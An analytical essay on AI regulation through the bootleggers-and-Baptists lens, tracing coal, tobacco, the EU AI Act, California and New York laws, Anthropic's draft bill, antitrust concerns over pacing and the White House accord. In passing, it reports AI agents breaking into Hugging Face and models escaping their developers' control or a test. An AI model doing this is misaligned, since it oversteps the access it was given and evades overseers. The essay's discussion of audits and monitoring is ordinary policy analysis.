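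Two differences make the comparison less encouraging for AI. The scientists who established that CFCs damage the ozone layer did not work for DuPont, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. DuPont also had an easier choice than Anthropic would face, because CFCs brought in only around 2% of its sales and it had other chemicals to sell to the same customers. Anthropic's whole business is AI, and it has no substitute to offer if Congress decides that AI is too dangerous.

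## How mixed coalitions shape the details of rules

DuPont and the environmental campaigners agreed on ending CFCs but not on how long DuPont could sell its substitutes. Yandle's theory predicts this pattern. Everyone in a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists supports the goal, so a company gains little by arguing over it. Instead, the company tries to shape the clauses that determine what the rule will cost and who will pay.

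Yandle is suspicious of several kinds of clause. A technology standard requires particular equipment rather than a result, which suits a company that already uses the equipment or owns the patent. A grandfather clause exempts existing plants or products, and a special review for newcomers has much the same effect. A tax on emissions would also reduce pollution, but Yandle jokes that only economists lobby for one.

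The clauses to watch in AI laws are size thresholds, penalties, preemption and the power to stop a release. Any of them can burden rivals, spare the company that asked for it or serve the public purpose, and some do all three. A company can gain from a clause without having put it there, so better evidence of its influence is a request from the company and a resulting change in the text.

### Scrubbers for clean coal

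In 1971 the US Environmental Protection Agency limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat in the coal they burned. A plant could comply by burning low-sulphur coal, most of which came from the West. Or it could burn high-sulphur coal from the East and install a scrubber, a costly device that removes sulphur from the smoke.

Congress took away the cheaper option in 1977 by requiring new plants to cut sulphur by a percentage, whatever coal they burned. Under the agency's 1979 rule, a plant had to remove 90% of the sulphur, or 70% if that left it below 0.6 pounds. Suppose untreated smoke from a western coal contained 1 pound and smoke from an eastern coal contained 6. The western coal would have met the old limit without a scrubber. Under the new rule, a plant burning it needed a scrubber to remove 70% of the sulphur, which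 left 0.3 pounds. A plant burning the eastern coal could comply by removing 90%, which left 0.6 pounds. Because both plants had to buy scrubbers, western coal lost much of its advantage.

Eastern high-sulphur coal interests welcomed the law, as did most environmental groups. Western miners and electricity customers had less reason to. The environmental groups wanted to protect the clear air of the West, and a scrubber did make a new western plant cleaner. But the law left old plants without scrubbers. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued that the law made new plants expensive and so gave electricity companies a reason to keep the old, dirty ones running.

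Later events suggest that prescribing the technology had mattered a great deal. In 1990 Congress capped the power industry's total sulphur emissions and let each plant decide how to comply. Many older plants switched to low-sulphur western coal, helped by cheaper rail freight. The new approach cut sulphur without protecting eastern mines, and Yandle says this kind of substitution separates bootleggers from Baptists.

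### Philip Morris and the tobacco law of 2009

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act gave the US Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids had wanted this for years. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, backed the bill. Its main rivals, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it. Opponents called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's best-known brand.

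The nickname referred to clauses that favoured whoever was already ahead. Cigarettes on the American market on 15 February 2007 could stay there without review. Makers of newer cigarettes had to get the FDA's approval or show that their product was substantially equivalent to an older one. New limits on advertising also made it harder for challengers to win customers. Health groups wanted new products reviewed because the industry had for decades sold "light" cigarettes that were no safer than ordinary ones. The review therefore served both public health and the market leader. The exemption for existing cigarettes is harder to justify on health grounds, although a law that took every brand off sale would never have passed.

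The law also banned flavoured cigarettes but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of sales. Its supporters accepted the exemption because they thought a menthol ban would stop the bill from passing. Philip Morris sold menthol cigarettes, but the exemption helped Lorillard most, because it owned Newport, the leading menthol brand. Lorillard had fought the law, so looking at who gained most from the exemption would not have shown who backed the law. The ban fell heavily on clove cigarettes, which came mainly from Indonesia, and in 2012 the World Trade Organization ruled that the United States had discriminated against them. The FDA proposed a menthol ban in 2022, and the Trump administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

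Philip Morris got less protection than its rivals had feared. In 2013 the FDA made its first decisions on whether newer cigarettes were equivalent to old ones, and the two it cleared were Lorillard's. In 2016 it extended the law to e-cigarettes. Hardly any had been on sale on the cut-off date in February 2007, so nearly all of them needed approval. The first one it approved, in 2021, was a Reynolds product. The cut-off date had also become a barrier for Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, which wanted to enter the e-cigarette business and had paid $12.8 billion for 35% of Juul. In 2022 the FDA ordered Juul's products off the market, though it soon suspended the order.

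### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. While the EU was negotiating the law, some officials wanted to treat general-purpose models as high-risk whatever people used them for. In 2022, OpenAI said in a paper it sent to European officials that GPT-3, one of its early models, was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. Time magazine published the paper in June 2023, a month after Altman's Senate testimony. Altman had also told reporters that May that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but he soon took the remark back.

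OpenAI's request would have moved duties from OpenAI to the companies that built products on its models. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, a selfish developer lobbies for the same shift. The request could also be defended on its merits, because the same AI system can be used to draft a birthday greeting or reject a job applicant, and only the second use needs close supervision.

The version the European Parliament adopted that June did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk and gave their developers a shorter list of duties. The text matches OpenAI's documented request, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

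Smaller companies made the next attempt to weaken these clauses. In late 2023, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany persuaded their governments to oppose binding rules for general-purpose models, but they got only part of what they wanted. The final law requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so a European start-up below that level escapes the strictest duties, which OpenAI must meet.

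### The amendments to SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a better-documented case of influence. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The original version would also have let the state's attorney general seek penalties for careless practices before anything had gone wrong.

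In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked the legislature to change the bill so that the state would punish companies mainly for actual catastrophes rather than for inadequate precautions, and to drop a planned agency. In August the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the agency and limited penalties to cases of real harm or an imminent threat to public safety. He credited Anthropic with several of the amendments but said he had not accepted everything it requested.

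These changes spared every large developer, Anthropic included, and raised no rival's costs. They may also have made the bill less effective, because a penalty after a catastrophe does little to deter a company that the catastrophe would bankrupt anyway. Anthropic's defence is that a stronger bill could not pass. Amodei gave his account in a December 2026 post, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carries in full in Chinese translation. He writes that the large companies loathed SB 1047 far more than most legislation, and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was at least neutral. He spent weeks rereading the bill and asking other companies about their objections, and wrote most of the letter on amendments himself. He also read some public choice theory, the economic study of politics that includes Stigler's work, to check whether the warnings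 about regulatory capture were right. He decided that capture happens in some industries but that critics' use of the idea against AI rules makes almost no sense.

If Amodei is right about the politics, the weaker duties were needed to pass a law. But Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the amended bill, and Newsom vetoed it. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. One of his stated reasons for rejecting the bill was therefore its exemption for small developers, which a rent-seeking company would be expected to oppose.

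### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE that December only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law.

| | SB 1047, amended | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million for one model | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million spent on computing | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue |
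| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Publish a safety plan and test results, report incidents within 15 days | Safety plan, no release at unreasonable risk, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

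All of these thresholds do the opposite of the clauses in the coal and tobacco laws, which spared established producers and burdened new ones. A start-up that trains a small model has no duties under any of the AI laws, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the main ones. This is strong evidence against the simple rent-seeking account, at least for the state laws.

The companies did better on the duties and penalties. SB 53 caps the fine for a violation at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the law's revenue threshold and very little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. In the two-lab game described earlier, a fine doesn't change the labs' behavior unless it outweighs the profit from racing. A lab that wanted a common constraint should have asked for a much larger fine.

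Companies took different positions on SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law allows a limited version of this, letting companies report incidents under a federal rule that California accepts as equivalent. This fits OpenAI's request, but legislators could easily have thought of it themselves to avoid duplicate paperwork.

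An earlier version of SB 53 would eventually have required outside audits, but the legislature removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed the law's protection for whistleblowers, which helps the companies and has no obvious safety benefit. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that fewer employees qualify than critics had wanted. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so an engineer who happens to discover a danger may not be protected.

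Amodei blames the compromises on the same problem as in 2024. By his account, Anthropic had written a stronger draft, which was one of the sources for SB 53, and the bill's author then had to weaken the text until a second large company would at least stay neutral. He has an interest in this account, which gives Anthropic credit for the law and blames other companies for its gaps. But it fits the companies' public positions, and the influence it describes is documented and unusual, with one company pushing to strengthen a bill and others to weaken it.

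In New York, trade groups that represent Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed RAISE, and Clark of Anthropic criticised it. The rewritten version dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut penalties by 90%, so the industry got the weaker law it wanted. It also got nearly the same law in New York and California, which lowers compliance costs. But Hochul's wish to match California's existing law could explain most of the changes.

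*Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's comparison of AI laws, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law. Yandle would expect this, because companies can support such a law while changing almost nothing. Legislators may also copy existing practice because they know companies can follow it.

By 2026 companies had started to back competing bills. In Illinois, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI supported SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for deaths or serious injuries to 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic opposed it. A company seeking insurance should want a liability shield more than any other clause, and this one covered exactly the disasters that frontier AI companies cite when they ask for rules. Illinois instead adopted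 SB 315, which requires outside audits, and Amodei says that Anthropic played a key part in it. Anthropic then split with OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts proposal that, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Audits cost Anthropic money too, but less than they cost a company that has not prepared for them, so Anthropic's support could be public-spirited, commercial or both.

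### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Google, Meta and OpenAI supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, which would have removed rules without replacing them. Anthropic opposed it. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from a budget bill. President Trump then tried an executive order in December, which told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the administration disliked. That effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

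Preemption became more respectable when its supporters offered something in return. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes how Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws. He finally persuaded Lori Trahan, who wrote that Mythos's cyberattack abilities had moved her to act. Their draft offered Democrats federal safety duties and Republicans a single national rule. Its most demanding duty was outside audits, which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes built on those in the Illinois bill. If the moratorium had passed a year earlier, Illinois could not have supplied the example.

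OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, in the same week that the draft appeared and Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The timing shows at most that OpenAI knew when to publish. It doesn't show that OpenAI shaped the draft, because Obernolte had wanted preemption for months and many other people were asking him for it.

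The American Bazaar (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Whether Anthropic would accept a bill that blocked state rules therefore depended largely on what it considered rigorous.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in October 2026

On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the draft represented the company's proposals (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Readers can therefore see directly what the company asked for, without inferring it from other people's amendments.

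The draft allowed the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

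Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the figures came straight from California law. They did, but that law, SB 53, uses them to define the catastrophes that a company must discuss in its published safety plan, so a high figure means a shorter plan. In Anthropic's draft, they determined whether the government could act at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A court might well have found that a similar incident threatened less than $1 billion in damage. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

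The court would have decided every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have had to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone. This objection is a little unfair, because Commerce would already have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or huge losses. His other complaint, that the draft stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, is stronger, because this might have made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

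In his December post, Amodei defends the use of courts by arguing that an agency with unlimited power over releases doesn't have to work carefully and may end up approving too much, while one that must justify itself to a judge becomes stricter and more rigorous. This is possible, but he names no agency that behaved this way. Mowshowitz (2026) had argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, an October reply to Cimino, that a dangerous model has to be taken down first and argued about afterward. He pointed out that the government had already forced one Anthropic model, Fable 5, off the market without any proper procedure, and said he would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court. That design would keep the judicial review Amodei wants while letting the government remove a dangerous model before the court rules.

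Under the draft, independent evaluators would have had to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under such a rule to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. Commerce could never set standards for them or define a safe model. Because the draft also overrode state laws on frontier AI, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

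None of these clauses burdens a rival. Every large developer benefits from cheap audits and from a government that finds it hard to stop a release, and cheap audits would especially help a newcomer. Insurance explains the draft much better than rent-seeking does. Anthropic also had a defensible reason to want protection from arbitrary government action, because it had already been a target of it. Parts of the draft were stronger. Hashim thinks its clauses on company security, escaped models and automated AI research improved on the bill that Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

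The size threshold in the framework behind Anthropic's draft is also hard to explain as protection against competitors. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June to cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development. The computing threshold is ten times lower than California's, but the financial test still exempts small companies. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with nothing yet to sell, which SB 53's main duties would not. Such a laboratory could become a rival to Anthropic, but it could also build a dangerous model, so the clause serves the public purpose even if it also helps Anthropic.

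Within days of the leak, Cimino promised to revise the wording on preemption. Amodei now writes that the clause was too broad, that Anthropic should not have packaged the text as a complete bill, and that he had not read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. This is a weak excuse, because drafts shown to legislators can influence a law even when the chief executive has not read them. But he also promised that Anthropic will support federal rules that act mainly as a floor beneath state laws, and outsiders can check whether it does.

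### Three proposals in Congress

In early December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three frontier AI proposals, all of them stronger than Anthropic's draft:

| | Who tests the models | How the government can stop a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden on frontier AI |
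| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent organisations | By blocking a dangerous model | Kept |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval that every advanced model needs | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Kept |

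The July version of FRONTIER set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision dropped this preemption of state rules, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. This suggests that Republican support had depended on preemption, though Trahan and Obernolte are still talking. Democrats, who will control Congress from January, have less need to offer preemption. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so it requires the least of companies.

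MONITOR revives the licence that Altman requested in 2023. Of the three, it is closest to the barrier to entry that Stigler described, and the approval process could help a company that already has lawyers and test results. But a licence is also the most direct way to keep a dangerous model off the market. Yandle's advice to read the details matters most here, because a licence for the few developers at the frontier is a safeguard, but extending it to small open-source developers would make it look much more like a cartel.

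The SAFE AI Act contains the clauses that a selfish developer should like least. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, the reverse of the liability shield OpenAI backed in Illinois. It would also let the government set safety standards and limit how fast capabilities grow. Its government evaluators resemble the embedded evaluators Amodei has asked for, but this does not establish that he influenced the text, because a member of Congress could have taken the idea from the White House accord or the nuclear industry. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The delay spares every company, but a new regulator also needs time to hire people who can test a frontier model.

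None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, so Anthropic has much reason to campaign for them only if it wanted a common constraint rather than insurance. Its response will help to show which it wanted. Amodei has said that Anthropic will support bills that fit its principles.

Outsiders have much less evidence about bills drafted in private. Semafor reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were commenting on an unpublished safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Newsquawk, a financial news service, relayed a report by Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put agreement on the bill on hold. If so, one company delayed a bill that Thune, the Senate majority leader, supported. Without the text, nobody outside the talks can tell whether a company objects because a draft is too strict or because it is too weak.

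### Safeguards against capture

In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other campaigners asked for safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, compulsory audits by independent assessors, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment on independent audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid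 auditors for accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a good report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most.

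Anthropic's October draft would have let developers choose and pay their own evaluators, as the factories had done. Its ban on fees that depend on the result would not have removed the incentive to go easy on developers, because an evaluator who finds too much can still lose next year's contract. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside auditors by 31 December, which creates the same incentive. A central fund and random assignment would be cheap to add. The second measurement would be harder to add, because an inspector can put another probe in a chimney but has no equally simple way to check whether a model would help to build a weapon.

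Evaluators who work inside a company see more than those who only visit, but they may come to share its outlook. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, moves them between sites partly for this reason. If the government paid evaluators, they would have no commercial incentive to please a developer, but they might still want to please it in the hope of a much better-paid job there.

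The case for leaving states free to act is that a company must then win in many places rather than one. The audit clause supports this, since California dropped it but it survived in Illinois and later reached Congress. But states can also copy one another's weak laws, as New York largely did with California's.

The leak of Anthropic's draft is some evidence for a simpler safeguard, which is to publish the bills that companies give to legislators. The draft had been circulating on Capitol Hill before Politico obtained it. Within four days of publication, Anthropic had told lawmakers that it would rewrite the preemption clause.

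## Agreements to slow AI development and the cartel objection

A joint limit on the pace of development is the hardest of the AI companies' requests to judge because, unlike tests, audits and incident reports, it restricts competition between them. People who fear that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe want the leading developers to slow down together, but developers that simply wanted to spend less and charge more would want the same thing.

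### What competition law forbids

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less, usually by fixing prices, limiting output or dividing up customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the clearest violations, such as price-fixing, without considering any justification for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs how an agreement harms competition against how it helps.

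Competitors can also agree to improve their products more slowly. Suppose two AI companies each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mostly to take customers from each other. If both cut this to $10 billion, they keep the same customers and save $10 billion each, while customers pay the same price for a model that improves more slowly. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. But exhaust cleaning protects the public, whereas AI companies say the technology they would be slowing endangers it.

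American courts may not care about that difference. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society said low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true, because Congress had already chosen competition.

However, companies can legally ask the government to restrict competition. In the 1950s a group of railways, acting as bootleggers, hired a publicity firm to campaign for laws against trucks, partly through citizens' groups that appeared independent and served as the Baptists. The Supreme Court held in 1961 that the Sherman Act did not prohibit the campaign. Altman and Amodei can therefore lobby Congress together for a limit on the pace of AI development, but they risk breaking the law if they agree on one privately.

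### The owl and the timber company

Yandle's spotted-owl case shows why the lawful route is still open to suspicion. When protection for the owl closed federal forests and lumber prices rose, Weyerhaeuser could sell timber from its own land at the higher price, while mills that depended on federal timber had less to sell. If a company sells a million logs a year from its own land and the price rises from $100 to $120 each, it will earn an extra $20 million a year from the same number of logs.

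If the timber companies had agreed among themselves to cut fewer trees, they would have formed a cartel. Courts and agencies instead imposed the limits that protected the owls' forest, so the higher prices were legal.

A good AI model already on sale is the closest equivalent to Weyerhaeuser's private forest. If new models arrive more slowly, the company with the best one can sell it for longer before a competitor overtakes it. But a limit on the pace of AI research would also apply to the leader's own research, whereas most of Weyerhaeuser's land was outside the restrictions. How much the leader gains depends on how the limit works.

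### Amodei's plan of September 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That month 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter about pacing. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, but they didn't ask for permission to make a deal among themselves.

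Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its models, training methods and safety work. They check whether it keeps its promises and report incidents.
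2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The second step is the one that resembles a cartel, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. He also wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". People who want a common constraint want it so that no company loses ground by being careful, but a member of a cartel could use Amodei's words to describe the cartel's benefits.

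### The lawsuit over the plan

Six days after Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs argue that a slowdown would make paid subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely on public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow waiver from competition law for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The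 plaintiffs treat Amodei's call for a waiver as proof that he knew the legal risk, and Altman's willingness to proceed without one as proof of intent.

The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their executives hold similar opinions. In their statements, none of the executives set a date or said how much slower anyone would go. Lehane's statement is the most useful to the plaintiffs, but companies can work together on safety tests without agreeing to limit research.

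The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares Amodei's alarm about AI but objects to who would be in charge. He says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' fears are fake. They also have mixed motives, since they are asking for three times their losses.

### The antitrust exemption

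Before Amodei's essay, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

Accounts differ on how narrow an exemption the companies want. Amodei asked for a waiver that would cover "certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let engineers compare how their models escaped from a test, while a broad exemption could also protect an agreement about when to release the next model.

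Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the companies' sincerity because they are asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time. But a company that wants every developer held to the same limit has reason to ask for both, since either a law or an agreement between companies would stop the race. Ferguson would have more reason for suspicion if a company asked for the exemption but opposed a government limit on the speed of development. Amodei has asked Congress to set such a limit. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes.

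In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they want the safety talks to continue and propose a structure for them. Competition lawyers are less hostile but mostly agree that the companies don't need an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of experts whether a joint slowdown called for special treatment. Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

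Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. This could answer the best argument for an exemption, that legal uncertainty deters companies from lawful cooperation. Lawfare, a legal publication, has made that argument about the leading AI developers. A letter would cover only the plan the companies had disclosed, so a company that wanted safety talks would lose little by accepting one instead of an exemption. If a joint slowdown is illegal, a letter would not help, and only Congress can change that, by exempting the slowdown or by setting the limit itself.

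### The White House accord

President Trump chose self-regulation. The accord of 29 September has the formal title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

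- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives everyone's reports

The accord does not limit the pace of development, so it gives the companies no cartel profit from slower progress. This may help explain why Nvidia could sign it, since a slowdown would reduce a chipmaker's sales. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors that meet to discuss safety can easily start discussing release dates, and the accord gives them no antitrust immunity if they do.

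Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In December the companies agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, writes that they will form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January, and aim to hold a board review by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Ferguson, who doubts the companies' sincerity, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the timetable with them.

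Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord has a giant loophole, and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so she would profit from a rule that required accreditation, but her question is still a good one.

### The speed limit of November 2026

Amodei's second essay turned the idea of pacing into a specific rule. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build more capable successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. As he describes it, the wait restricts research but not sales, so customers could use the new model in the meantime.

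The rule targets recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, because AI does more of the work. If a better model makes research faster, keeping it out of research for a while slows the development of the next one.

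Anthropic has promised, "as an experiment", to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the company's six-week training delay, which is now due to end in January. It also reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Amodei does not say how serious the issues were.

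These measures would probably not slow AI down much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effects with a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works:

| Measure | Lifland's estimate of the delay | Gould and Bostock's estimate of the delay to superintelligence |
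|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months until AI does all AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, for the same two milestones | 37 days |
| Six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate | None given |

A wait can delay AI development by more than its own length because companies repeat it with each new AI model, but the total delay stays small because researchers keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates come from the same underlying model, so their rough agreement does not independently confirm either. Both fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

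Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that stopping is the only sensible course, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. If dangerous AI were six generations of models away, a 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

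The figures suggest that Anthropic's wait is weak both as a safety measure and as a cartel. An agreement that delays better products by a few weeks saves its members little money and gives them little time to charge more. Members would be more tempted to profit from the wait if an agency lengthened it to a year.

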